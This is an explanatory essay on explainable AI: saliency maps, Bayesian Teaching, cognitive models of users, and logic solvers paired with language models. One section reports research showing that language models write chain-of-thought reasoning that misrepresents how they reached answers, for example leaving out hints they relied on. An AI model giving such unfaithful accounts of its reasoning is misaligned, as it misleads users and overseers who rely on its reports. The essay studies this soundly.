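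These estimates show people which concepts to label, but don't correct the concepts themselves. Choosing concepts this way uses people's time better than choosing at random or relying on an ordinary system's confidence, which can be high even for a wrong concept.

Correcting one concept at a time can make a correct answer wrong. Suppose the exclusive-or network is given 1 and 0, classifies them as 0 and 1, and still outputs the correct answer, 1. If a user corrects only the first digit, the system has 1 and 1, and its answer changes to 0. The user has to correct both digits, or the developer has to retrain the network on the corrections. In the driving example, users may never look at the concepts, because the car keeps stopping when it should.

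### What a valid derivation proves

A regulator might ask for a proof that a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians. A solver can prove that the car stops whenever the network's "pedestrian" concept is on. If the network turns on "red light" for pedestrians instead, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for them.

A network that has learned a shortcut can reason validly from wrong concepts and still give the correct answer, so a correct answer is little evidence that the concepts are right. This may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers under the same rules and conditions. Anyone who wants to rely on the network's reasons or reuse its concepts has to test the concepts directly, for instance by showing the network a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights and checking whether it reports a red light.

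## Can a model of the user's mind predict which explanation will work?

A passenger in the car that mistook pedestrians for red lights would probably not think to check its concepts, because people tend to assume that an AI sees what they see. A good explanation would correct that assumption when it is wrong. Designers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it does this, but they can't run an experiment for every explanation of every model. Some researchers therefore build cognitive models, which are computer models of the mental steps a person takes to reach a judgement. These models are meant to predict the answers people will give, whereas the cognitive window only set rough limits on what people can take in. A program can use a cognitive model to choose between explanations, and designers can use one to simulate users before recruiting real ones.

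### Choosing an explanation by its likely effect

Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as a short lesson. The teacher is a program with a set of explanations it could show and a target belief that it wants the learner to reach, such as "the network will classify this image as a flagpole". Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule for choosing:

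*P*ₜ(*x* | Θ) = *P*ₗ(Θ | *x*) × *P*(*x*) ÷ (sum of *P*ₗ(Θ | *x′*) × *P*(*x′*) over all candidates *x′*)

Here Θ is the target belief and *x* is one candidate explanation. Under a model of the learner, *P*ₗ(Θ | *x*) is the probability that the learner reaches the target belief after seeing *x*. *P*(*x*) is the prior, the probability of showing *x* before considering its effect. The probability of showing an explanation is therefore proportional to its prior times the probability that it leads the learner to the target belief.

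Suppose three candidate explanations have equal prior probability and would lead the learner to the target belief with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives the probabilities with which the teacher shows them, which are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. A designer who wants only one explanation can choose the first. The prior can also favour short explanations. If the first candidate is long and gets a prior of 0.2, while the others get 0.4 each, multiplying each prior by the probability of success gives 0.18, 0.20 and 0.04, so the second candidate has the highest score.

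Yang and colleagues argue that every method of explanation assumes some kind of learner, even if its designers never describe one. On their account, SHAP assumes a person who adds up the scores. Designers who state the assumption can test it and replace it if it is wrong.

Designers who use the rule judge an explanation by the belief it produces, but a person can reach a true belief for a false reason, such as the "employment stability" that the bank's model didn't use. They therefore have to remove false explanations from the candidates before applying the rule.

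### Saliency maps from random masks

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification. Bayesian Teaching can produce one by treating each mask that could cover the image as a candidate explanation. The method has three steps:

1. Generate 1,000 random masks. Each is a smooth pattern of values from 0, which hides a pixel, to 1, which shows it.
2. Multiply the image by each mask and run the network on the result.
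3. Average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the probability that the network assigned to the target class.

This example uses only three masks on a picture with a barn on the left and a flagpole on the right. The network gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.1 when it receives only the left half, 0.8 with only the right half, and 0.6 with both. The left half appears in the first and third masks, so its value in the map is (0.1 + 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.47. The right half gets (0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.93, so the map highlights the flagpole.

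In a picture of seven goldfish, the average of the masks is more likely than the single best mask to highlight all seven, because a mask that reveals any one of them may be enough for the network to answer "goldfish".

Engineers had already developed this calculation, called RISE, without using the theory of teaching. The "learner" in it is the network itself, since the weights are the network's own outputs. This helps make the map faithful, but nothing in the calculation represents a person, so it can't predict what people will conclude from the map.

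### Expecting the AI to agree

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency maps and example images on 631 people recruited online. Each person saw 150 images and predicted which of two labels a "robot" would choose for each. The robot was an image classifier based on a neural network, and it labelled 50 of the images correctly and 100 incorrectly. Participants got no feedback on their predictions. Some saw only the image and the labels, while others also saw saliency maps, four example images from the training data, or both.

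To choose the examples, the researchers simulated a learner who had seen only those four images, two from each category. They used a version of the same network that computes how well the new image fits each pair. If the new image fits the flagpole pair three times as well as the barn pair, the simulated learner predicts "flagpole" with a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The researchers called a set helpful if the simulated learner predicted the robot's answer with a probability above 0.8. For comparison, they showed some participants "random" sets, whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

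People who saw no explanation mostly expected the robot to choose the true label. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection because people use their own judgement of the image to predict the robot's choice.

| Correct predictions of the robot's answer | No explanation (76 people) | Maps and helpful examples (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the robot was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
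| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Someone who knew every true label and always expected the robot to choose it would have scored 100, 0 and 33 per cent.

The overall gain depends on how often the robot is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong two times out of three. If people predicted a classifier's right and wrong answers as accurately as they did here, these explanations would make their predictions worse overall for any classifier that is right more than about 64 per cent of the time. The explanations may also have made people more suspicious in general. Participants became less likely to expect the true label both when the robot was right (from 85 to 79 per cent) and when it was wrong (from 67 to 56 per cent). The drop was larger when the robot was wrong, so the explanations helped people tell the two situations apart, but only a little.

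The evidence for projection is stronger. Seven other people had rated how confidently they could tell each pair of categories apart. On familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the robot's right answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Projection would produce this pattern, because a person who is sure that a picture shows a barn will expect the robot to agree. Saliency maps weakened the pattern and mainly helped people predict mistakes, while helpful examples mainly helped them predict right answers. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two breeds of terrier.

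When the robot was right, people predicted its answer better if they had seen examples that worked well on the simulated learner. When the robot was wrong, the simulated learner's results had no detectable relation to people's (p = 0.89). One likely reason is that the simulated learner started with no preference between the labels, while people started out expecting the robot to be right. Yang and colleagues describe their method as well calibrated to human users, but that is true only for cases where the robot is right, and people need more help predicting its answer when it is wrong.

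### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) added that expectation to the model. According to their theory, a person starts with her own guess about the label, then compares the AI's explanation with the ones she would have given. If she would point to the walls to justify "barn" and to the pole to justify "flagpole", a map that highlights the pole makes her think the AI chose "flagpole".

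In the theory, her belief that the AI chose a class *c* is proportional to her starting belief in *c* times the likelihood of the AI's map *e* given *c*. That likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to *e′*, the map she would have drawn for the same class:

likelihood = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − sim(*e*, *e′*)))

sim(*e*, *e′*) = Σ *eᵢe′ᵢ* ÷ (√Σ *eᵢ*² × √Σ *e′ᵢ*²)

The sums run over the pixels, and the similarity is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps that don't overlap. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people apply what they know about one thing to another less as the two become less similar. The number λ controls how quickly this happens.

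Suppose an image has only three regions, and the AI's map gives the walls 0.5, the pole 1 and the sky 0. The person would mark only the walls if she were explaining "barn", and only the pole if she were explaining "flagpole". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.45 to her "barn" map and 0.89 to her "flagpole" map. With λ set to 3, the AI's map is about 3.8 times as likely if the AI chose "flagpole" as if it chose "barn". If she first thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the AI chose "flagpole", seeing the map raises that to 62 per cent.

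The researchers registered six hypotheses before collecting data. They used 89 images, 30 that a neural network had classified correctly and 59 that it had classified wrongly. To measure starting beliefs, they had 41 people predict the network's answers without maps. Another 46 people made the same predictions with maps. Separate groups drew the maps that people would have given, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives. The researchers then tested whether the model could match the answers of the people who saw maps, adjusting only λ to fit them.

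Without maps, people expected the network to be right in 73 per cent of trials. Maps raised the share of the network's mistakes that people predicted correctly from about 33 to 47 per cent, and slightly lowered the share of its right answers that they predicted correctly, from about 86 to 83 per cent. The model's figures for people who saw maps were close, at 45 and 84 per cent. It also did well across images of varying quality, including the 33 images for which the maps made people's predictions worse.

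The data supported all six hypotheses. Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between the model's results and people's accuracy on each image, although they had not registered that analysis in advance. This correlation probably overstates how good the theory is, because people's starting beliefs alone account for much of the difference between images. In a fairer test, the model did better than those starting beliefs (p = 0.006). It also did better than a version that compared maps by adding up their differences pixel by pixel (p = 0.02) and one in which the likelihood didn't fall steadily as the maps became less similar (p = 0.003). In these tests, the researchers fitted λ to 88 images and tested the model on the remaining one, repeating this for every image.

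The drawings are the weakest part of the evidence. The original rule for excluding careless participants would have removed 82 per cent of one group, so the researchers relaxed it after seeing the data, though the conclusions were the same under both rules. The two groups also had different instructions, and only the second group's came close to asking for an explanation. For the true label, people only had to outline the object, while for the alternative they had to mark what they believed the robot had looked at.

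The method needs people to draw new maps for every image, a limit Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But once those maps exist, a designer could use them to compare any number of saliency methods on that image without running a new experiment for each.

### Seven ways to use weights and rules

A bank's data come in tables, so a person reading an explanation has to calculate or follow conditions instead of comparing pictures. Two common formats are weights and rules. A weights explanation multiplies each attribute by a factor and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the predicted class. A rules explanation is a small decision tree. Earlier experiments disagreed about which format people understand better.

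Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, first listened to 24 students thinking aloud as they used both formats. The students predicted a network's output, then tried to change one attribute so that the output would flip. From their comments, the researchers identified seven strategies and built them into a cognitive model named CoXAM:

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
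| Predict the output | Weights | Roughly multiply and add the most important terms |
| Predict the output | Weights | Judge by which attributes look high or low and which way each one pushes, without arithmetic |
| Predict the output | Rules | Follow the tree from one threshold to the next |
| Flip the output | Weights | Divide the total by one attribute's factor to find the change needed |
| Flip the output | Weights | Move an influential attribute until the result seems to flip |
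| Flip the output | Rules | Move an attribute across a threshold on the current path |
| Flip the output | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

One student, for example, had a total of 290 and a factor of 90 for a mushroom's height. He needed a negative total, and 290 ÷ 90 is a little over 3, so he considered reducing the height by 4.

All seven strategies draw on the same simulated memory, which comes from ACT-R, an established theory of how the mind works. Each remembered fact has an activation:

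activation = ln(sum of 1/√*t* over all past uses) − mismatches with the cue + random noise

where *t* is the time since each use. The simulated person recalls the fact only if its activation is above a threshold. Ignoring mismatches and noise, a fact she used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29, and one she used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1) = −2.30. If the threshold is −1, she remembers the first and not the second.

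A weight is stored as one fact in this memory. Each branching point in a tree takes several facts, because the person has to remember the attribute, the threshold and where each branch leads. Following a path through two branching points can require seven recalls in a row. If each recall succeeds nine times out of ten, the person completes the path less than half the time. Forgetting one weight is less serious, because the person can still use the others.

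CoXAM then simulates how a person turns evidence into an answer. Psychologists often describe a quick choice as a running total that drifts towards one answer, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. For this process, CoXAM uses two approximations:

chance of choosing the favoured answer ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*ae*/*s*²))

expected time ≈ (*a*/*e*) × tanh(*ae*/*s*²)

*e* is the strength of the evidence, *s* is the noise, and *a* is the effort, meaning how far the total has to drift before the person decides. For weights, *e* is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If three attributes contribute 6, −2 and −1, then *e* is 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. With *s* and *a* both set to 1, the simulated person chooses the favoured answer 66 per cent of the time. Doubling the effort raises this to 79 per cent, but the decision takes more than three times as long. If all three attributes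 push the same way, *e* is 1 and the 66 per cent rises to 88 per cent with no extra effort.

Finally, the model has to choose a strategy. It values each one by

chance of success − γ × expected time

where γ is the cost of a second. In the simulations for wine, following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging by weights without arithmetic took 11.1 seconds. If a second costs 0.01, the slower strategy has to be more than two percentage points more accurate to be worth using. A small neural network, trained in advance on four other datasets, learns to make this choice. The strategies are easy to read, but the part of the model that chooses between them is a black box.

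### Wine and mushrooms

To test the model, Rawshan and colleagues recruited 340 people online. Each made 40 predictions of a network's output and 40 attempts to flip it. (The researchers report 27,600 trials in total, slightly more than the 27,200 these figures imply.) Some participants classified wines and others mushrooms, using six attributes and uninformative labels such as "Type 1". Each person learned from weights, rules or a mixture of the two. They saw the explanation in only some trials, so the others tested memory. The researchers selected cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time in both formats, so neither format could do better just by matching the network more often.

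| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, predict the output from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine, flip the output | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Mushrooms, predict the output with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |

Weights therefore worked better for wine and rules for mushrooms. The researchers found no significant difference for flipping the mushroom output. People who could see the rules for wine predicted 74.8 per cent of outputs correctly, so much of the difficulty in the memory trials was probably remembering the rules.

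The researchers suggest that wine quality fits a weighted sum better, while the mushroom data are less linear. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, and two datasets are too few to tell which reason matters more. Because every group saw explanations, the study can compare the formats but can't show how much either adds to what people learn from feedback alone.

Inaccurate explanations partly caused the low scores for flipping. The network's answer often changed at a different point from the explanation's, so people in the simulations succeeded more often when they moved an attribute well past the point the explanation gave. An explanation can match a network on 90 per cent of cases and still be wrong about where the answer flips, which is what a refused loan applicant wants to know.

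### How well does CoXAM fit?

Rawshan and colleagues compared CoXAM with two simpler kinds of model. One used the tree or the weighted sum itself to predict people's answers, with some allowance for random mistakes. The other ignored the explanation and predicted each answer from the most similar earlier cases. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for better models:

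BIC = 2 × misfit + number of fitted parameters × ln(number of answers)

The second term is a penalty for flexibility, since a model with more adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of answers. These are the average scores for people's 40 predictions:

| Group | CoXAM | Tree or weighted sum | Similar earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, rules | 48.8 | 57.3 | 66.8 |
| Wine, weights | 50.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 |
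| Mushrooms, rules | 52.5 | 47.1 | 55.4 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 54.1 | 77.7 | 63.6 |

CoXAM had the best score in three of these four groups, and the plain tree did better for mushrooms with rules. But by the same formula, a model that chose every answer by coin toss would score 55.5, and most of the simpler models did worse than that. CoXAM's scores were between 1.4 and 6.7 points better than chance, so it predicts people's answers better than the other models do, but still only roughly.

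CoXAM did much better on group averages. Across 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, its accuracy at predicting the output was typically within 1.8 percentage points of people's. For flipping the output, the typical error was 5.5 points. However, the researchers had fitted the model's parameters to the same people's answers, so this shows that CoXAM can reproduce people's accuracy, but not that it could have predicted it.

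For the flipping task, the researchers also compared CoXAM with a model that picks attributes in proportion to their overall SHAP importance. CoXAM had the lower BIC in all six groups, including those who saw a mixture of formats. But the published scores leave out the penalty for CoXAM's three fitted parameters. With a penalty for all three, CoXAM would fall behind in four of the six groups. One of the parameters mainly controls how much people change an attribute's value rather than which attribute they pick. With a penalty for only the other two, CoXAM would stay narrowly ahead.

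A cognitive model could still be useful if it explained why one format works better. In the simulations for wine, judging by weights without arithmetic was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for rough arithmetic. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, with 63 per cent against 53. Rawshan and colleagues think arithmetic did worse for wine because the numbers are larger and so harder to add mentally. The difference probably has another cause, because CoXAM seems unable to capture this effect. Its measure of evidence stays the same if every contribution is ten times larger, and each calculation takes two seconds whatever the numbers are.

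### Adding up the bars

The same team built a second model, CoAX, for feature attributions such as those from LIME and SHAP. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compares signed scores, which show which of two classes a feature pushes the prediction towards, with importance scores, which show only the features that support the prediction and how much. The simulated person stores earlier cases in memory and predicts new ones from the most similar and most recent. Some strategies compare all cases on the same few attributes, while others use the attributes that the explanation highlights.

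The team tested 335 people on three datasets with five attributes each. When signed scores were visible, everyone whose answers didn't look random seemed to use the same strategy of adding up the bars on each side. This makes forward simulation an easy test, because the total score already indicates the prediction. A person can add the bars correctly without learning anything about how the attributes affect the prediction.

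Trials without visible scores are therefore more informative. In these trials, people who had trained with either kind of score generally did better than people who had never seen an explanation, so they had evidently retained some of what they learned. The details varied between datasets.

People responded to importance scores in more varied ways. Between 37 and 39 per cent of sessions matched a strategy of guessing each feature's direction and adding up the scores. Another 22 to 35 per cent matched a strategy of ignoring the explanation. A few people looked for patterns in the scores alone. One student in the preliminary interviews expected the first class whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, which is a mistake because the effect of vinegar taint depends on how much of it the wine has.

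CoAX reproduced average accuracy closely, but its fit to individuals was again less convincing. Its average BIC (lower is better) was between 25.7 and 26.0 for the three groups, slightly worse than the score of about 25.0 that a coin toss would get on the 18 answers in each session. For people who saw signed scores, a small neural network scored 21.3 and a model based on similar cases scored 22.3. The published table nevertheless marks CoAX as the best. CoAX had the smallest misfit before BIC's penalty for adjustable parameters, but this is weak evidence when a model has several such parameters and only 18 answers to fit. The strategies it inferred for any one person are therefore also uncertain.

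COGAM, a 2020 method from Ashraf Abdul, Brian Lim and colleagues, instead measures and moderates the cognitive load of an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that developers could include load in what an explanation method tries to minimise. A simple version would be

error + μ × load

Suppose load is the number of terms and μ is 0.01. An explanation with nine terms that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases has a penalty of 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. One with three terms that is wrong in 8 per cent of cases has a penalty of 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, so the program would choose the shorter one. The prior in Bayesian Teaching can encode the same preference. In both cases, someone still has to run experiments to find out how much accuracy is worth giving up for each term removed, and the answer may differ between a loan officer and an applicant.

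### From six attributes to a loan file

Designers could use these models to test an explanation on simulated users before showing it to real ones. Rawshan and colleagues tried this with CoAX, varying the number of attributes from one to nine and the number of practice cases from one to 13. In the wine simulations, extra attributes made predictions worse for simulated users without explanations, while signed scores prevented the decline. The researchers rightly call these results hypotheses, since they had fitted the model only to people who saw five attributes. A real loan file may contain dozens of attributes, and people might invent a strategy that none of the students mentioned.

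Even a change of subject can matter. In the CoXAM simulations, the better strategy for weights differed between wine and mushrooms, although both tasks had six attributes and the same screen layout. A convincing test would fit the model to one dataset and publish its predictions for another before recruiting people for the second, which neither study did.

The participants were also a selected group. The CoXAM study excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check and kept 340, and the CoAX study excluded 165 and kept 335. A bank can't exclude customers who misread its explanations, and those customers may be the ones who most need better explanations. The experiments also measured how well people predict or change an AI's output, not how well they decide when to rely on its advice.

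The researchers chose subjects and labels that would keep participants' own knowledge out of the task. This makes it easier to study how people work through an explanation, but the experiments on belief projection show that people's own judgement strongly affects what they expect from an AI. CoXAM simulates memory, effort and arithmetic but not the user's own opinions, such as what makes a good wine, while the 2022 theory starts from people's opinions and leaves out memory and effort. A model of a loan applicant would need both, because she may already be sure that her steady job counts in her favour, and she also has to remember the explanation and work through it.

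## What does a logic engine add to a language model's account of its reasoning?

An applicant who finds weights or a decision tree hard to follow might prefer plain sentences, which language models write easily. Many of these models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning.

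### Which written steps mattered?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought contributes to the model's answer. They had the model finish the text 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps suggested in similar words that there might be a mistake. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

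The researchers called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of steps in their main test were consequential, and other language models had trouble finding them from the text alone. Even after the models were trained for the task, only 8 to 16 per cent of their top picks in correct solutions were consequential. In solutions with a wrong answer, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mistakes are easier to see.

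In another test, a small model judged 100 moral dilemmas in which most readers had thought the author was in the wrong. When the researchers added a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, the share of answers agreeing with it rose from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of responses with at least one reasoning step that affected the answer fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The cue had apparently settled most answers before the model wrote anything, so the moral reasoning that followed made little difference.

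A step can fail this test and still be necessary. If a model can redo a calculation every time it restarts, writing the calculation down won't change its chance of reaching the answer. Du and colleagues analysed the reasoning of models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, although some of the models that judged the steps were larger. Their results show that readers can't judge a step's importance from its wording, but they don't show that the steps are false.

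### From sentences to a proof

One way around the problem is to give the language model a smaller job. It translates the question into logic, and a solver derives the answer. The derivation then serves as the explanation. Take a puzzle about a bank's customers:

1. Only customers with a guarantor may borrow online.
2. No student has a guarantor.
3. Maria is a student.

May Maria borrow online? The language model translates the three sentences into formulas:

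for every *x*: if *online(x)* then *guarantor(x)*
for every *x*: if *student(x)* then not *guarantor(x)*
*student(maria)*

To prove a statement, the solver assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. If Maria is allowed to borrow online, the first formula implies that she has a guarantor, but the other two imply that she doesn't. So she isn't allowed to borrow online, and a program can translate these steps back into English for her. This explanation is faithful to the step that produced the answer, because the solver used only these formulas. It doesn't explain how the language model chose them.

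Suppose the model had confused "only" with "all" and translated the first sentence as:

for every *x*: if *guarantor(x)* then *online(x)*

The solver can no longer answer the question about Maria. If the bank asks about Omar, who has a guarantor, the solver proves that he may borrow online. That doesn't follow from the bank's rule, since a guarantor may be only one of several requirements. Every step of the proof is valid, so checking the logic can't reveal the mistake, just as it can't for a network whose symbols have unintended meanings.

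The choice of predicates also affects what the solver can infer. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, survey this kind of translation and give the example "Every student passed some exam". A model could translate it correctly with a single predicate, *passed_some_exam*, but the solver couldn't use the formula to work out which exam a student had passed, because it doesn't represent exams as separate things.

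### Logic-LM, LINC and an admission test

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established this approach for language models. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they differ. Logic-LM translates a problem into logic once, and if the solver can't run the result, the language model uses the error message to repair it. LINC makes several translations, runs each one, and takes the majority answer. On ProofWriter, a test with simple rules and facts, GPT-4 scored 68 per cent with a chain of thought, 79 per cent with Logic-LM and 98 per cent with LINC.

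Logic-LM did much worse on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from the American law school admission test. Only 33 per cent of its translations ran, and 60 per cent of those gave the right answer, so it solved 20 per cent of the puzzles. Its score rose to 43 per cent when it used a chain of thought after a failed translation. More than half of its correct answers then had no derivation, so such a system should show users whether each answer has one.

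The method in Ni and colleagues' paper makes up to 20 attempts at each puzzle:

1. The language model writes a plan in English, listing the people or things involved and how to express each condition.
2. It turns the plan into a program for the solver, with up to two repairs if the program doesn't run.
3. The solver tests every answer option. If none of them fits, or more than one does, the method discards the program.
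4. The remaining programs vote.

| Language model | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.1% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7% | 95.4% |

The third step accounts for most of the improvement with GPT-4, which scored 45 per cent without it. This step works because each exam question has exactly one right option. A customer's question to a bank may have several right answers or none, so the same check couldn't be used there.

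The comparison in the table also favours the solver, because it had 10 or 20 attempts while the chain of thought had one. But extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. With GPT-4o, a vote among 20 chains of thought was right 38 per cent of the time, while the solver method reached 78 per cent using about three times as much text.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The solver still helped DeepSeek-R1 but made no real difference to Kimi-K2.5. AR-LSAT probably can't separate the two methods at Kimi-K2.5's level. Ni and colleagues checked the 230 test questions and found eight with the wrong answer marked as correct and one that didn't match its puzzle, so a perfect reasoner would score only about 96 per cent on the original test.

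A user also needs to know how often the system gives a wrong answer with a valid derivation. For GPT-4, this happened on about 13 per cent of the puzzles. For Kimi-K2.5 it was about 4 per cent, and errors in the answer key could account for much of that.

### How often the translation is wrong

In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) tested translation separately from problem-solving. They gave language models one sentence at a time, along with a list of predicates and their meanings. A solver then checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the four models, correctly translated 94 per cent of 159 sentences from a logic course and 80 per cent of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a collection of short stories for testing reasoning.

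Small error rates add up, because one bad formula can spoil a proof. If a model translates each sentence correctly 94 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every sentence right 83 per cent of the time in a three-sentence puzzle and 54 per cent of the time in a ten-sentence one.

The reference formulas can also be wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in 42.5 per cent of FOLIO's validation set and 42 per cent of the test set of another collection, MALLS. Correcting them changed models' scores by up to 23 percentage points. The 80 per cent score comes from a different part of FOLIO, but if that part has similar errors, the score may be too low.

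Some of the errors in MALLS come from its instructions for human checkers. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the instructions allowed a formula meaning only that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim. They also allowed "there is something such that, if it is a turtle, it has a shell and can swim", which is true as long as something exists that isn't a turtle.

A translation can also be accurate but incomplete, because people leave out what everyone knows. If a contract rule mentions minors and the case concerns a girl of 15, the solver also needs a formula that classes people under 18 as minors. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that the solver Z3 answered "neutral" on legal questions notably more often than language models did, because the formulas did not contain enough information. Several models were most accurate when they reasoned over their own formulas instead of passing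 them to the solver, but their conclusions did not always match the solver's. Such an answer may be right because the model used knowledge that the formulas omit, in which case the formulas do not fully explain the answer.

### Checking a formula against a sentence

A syntax checker can find a missing bracket, and a solver can show that two formulas contradict each other, but neither can detect when "only" has been mistranslated as "all". Repairing a program until it runs doesn't fix such errors either. When Ni and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single attempt and allowed three repairs instead of two, slightly more programs ran, but accuracy fell from 46 to 37 per cent.

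The survey by Brunello and colleagues describes several checks that go further. One compares two candidate translations. If they aren't equivalent, the solver produces a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a language model decides which candidate fits the sentence. For the bank's first rule, the situation could be a customer who has a guarantor but may not borrow online. Only the correct formula allows such a customer. A bank employee who knows no logic could also decide this case.

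Another check translates the formula back into English and then into logic again, and the solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches unstable translations but can miss a mistake made both times. For example, the wrong formula about guarantors becomes "every customer with a guarantor may borrow online", which translates back into the same wrong formula. Someone still has to compare the new sentence with the original. If a language model makes that comparison, it may misread the original in the same way again.

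### Proofs in Lean

Mathematicians face the same problem when they use Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A language model might write a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*, so their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is even. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

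A checked proof shows that the theorem holds, but not how the model found the proof. The model may have remembered it from a textbook or found it after a thousand failed attempts. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof as one of the systems that combine neural networks with formal checking. It learned to prove theorems through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but its proofs contain no record of that training or of the search that produced them.

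This may not matter to a mathematician. Someone denied credit can ask why the system denied it or why they are not credit-worthy, and mathematicians usually want an answer to the second kind of question. A Lean proof can explain why a theorem is true without being faithful to the model's computation. But some proofs consist of a single command that starts an automatic procedure, so the reader learns that the theorem is true but not why.

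A theorem's statement can also mean something unexpected. Lean's standard definition of division makes any number divided by zero equal zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1 ÷ 0 = 0. The proof is correct under that definition, but a reader who doesn't know the definition would misunderstand what it proves.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested how well language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could formalise a logic textbook. When the models could work in repeated rounds, more of their code compiled, but no more of it passed the full test. The rounds seem to have helped them fix syntax errors but not errors in meaning.

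### Arguments that a user can contest

Many questions, such as whether an applicant can afford a loan, have no proof either way and depend on considerations for and against. Computational argumentation provides rules for weighing these considerations. A language model writes the arguments and gives each one a starting strength between 0 and 1. A formula then computes the strength of the claim from the arguments that support or attack it.

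One such formula, called DF-QuAD, works as follows when a claim has one supporter of strength *s* and one attacker of strength *a*. If the claim starts at *v*, its final strength is

*v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if *s* is greater than *a*
*v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) otherwise

Suppose the claim is "this applicant can afford the loan", with a starting strength of 0.5. The supporting argument, with a strength of 0.6, is that she has earned £30,000 a year for six years. The attacking argument, with a strength of 0.8, is that half her income goes on rent. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and a system that accepts only claims above 0.5 rejects it.

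The applicant can contest the argument about rent by pointing out that she has moved and her rent is now a quarter of her income. If this counterargument has a strength of 0.5, the same formula lowers the strength of the rent argument from 0.8 to 0.4. The claim's final strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system accepts it. She can check how her counterargument changed the verdict. Asking a chatbot to reconsider might also change its answer, but she wouldn't know whether the change was due to her point or just to the fact that she had objected.

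Gabriel Freedman, Francesca Toni and colleagues built a system of this kind, ArgLLMs, which judges whether claims are true. It was roughly as accurate as the same language models answering directly or with a chain of thought. Its main advantage is therefore that people can contest its verdicts.

The calculation is faithful, but it depends on strengths that come from the language model, and the formula doesn't explain why the rent argument has a strength of 0.8. Repetition can also distort the result. DF-QuAD combines two supporters of strength 0.6 into 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the model had stated the argument about her salary twice in different words, the claim's final strength would have been 0.52 instead of 0.4, and the system would have accepted the claim without any new evidence.

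### If the model is right anyway

The results for Kimi-K2.5 suggest that strong models don't need a solver for puzzles of this size. A model that can reliably translate a puzzle into symbols can often solve it too, in which case the solver adds computation without improving accuracy. Marra and colleagues point out that solvers can handle some problems with millions of variables, so they may still improve accuracy on much larger tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that translating open-ended reasoning into symbols is not feasible, which limits where solvers can be used.

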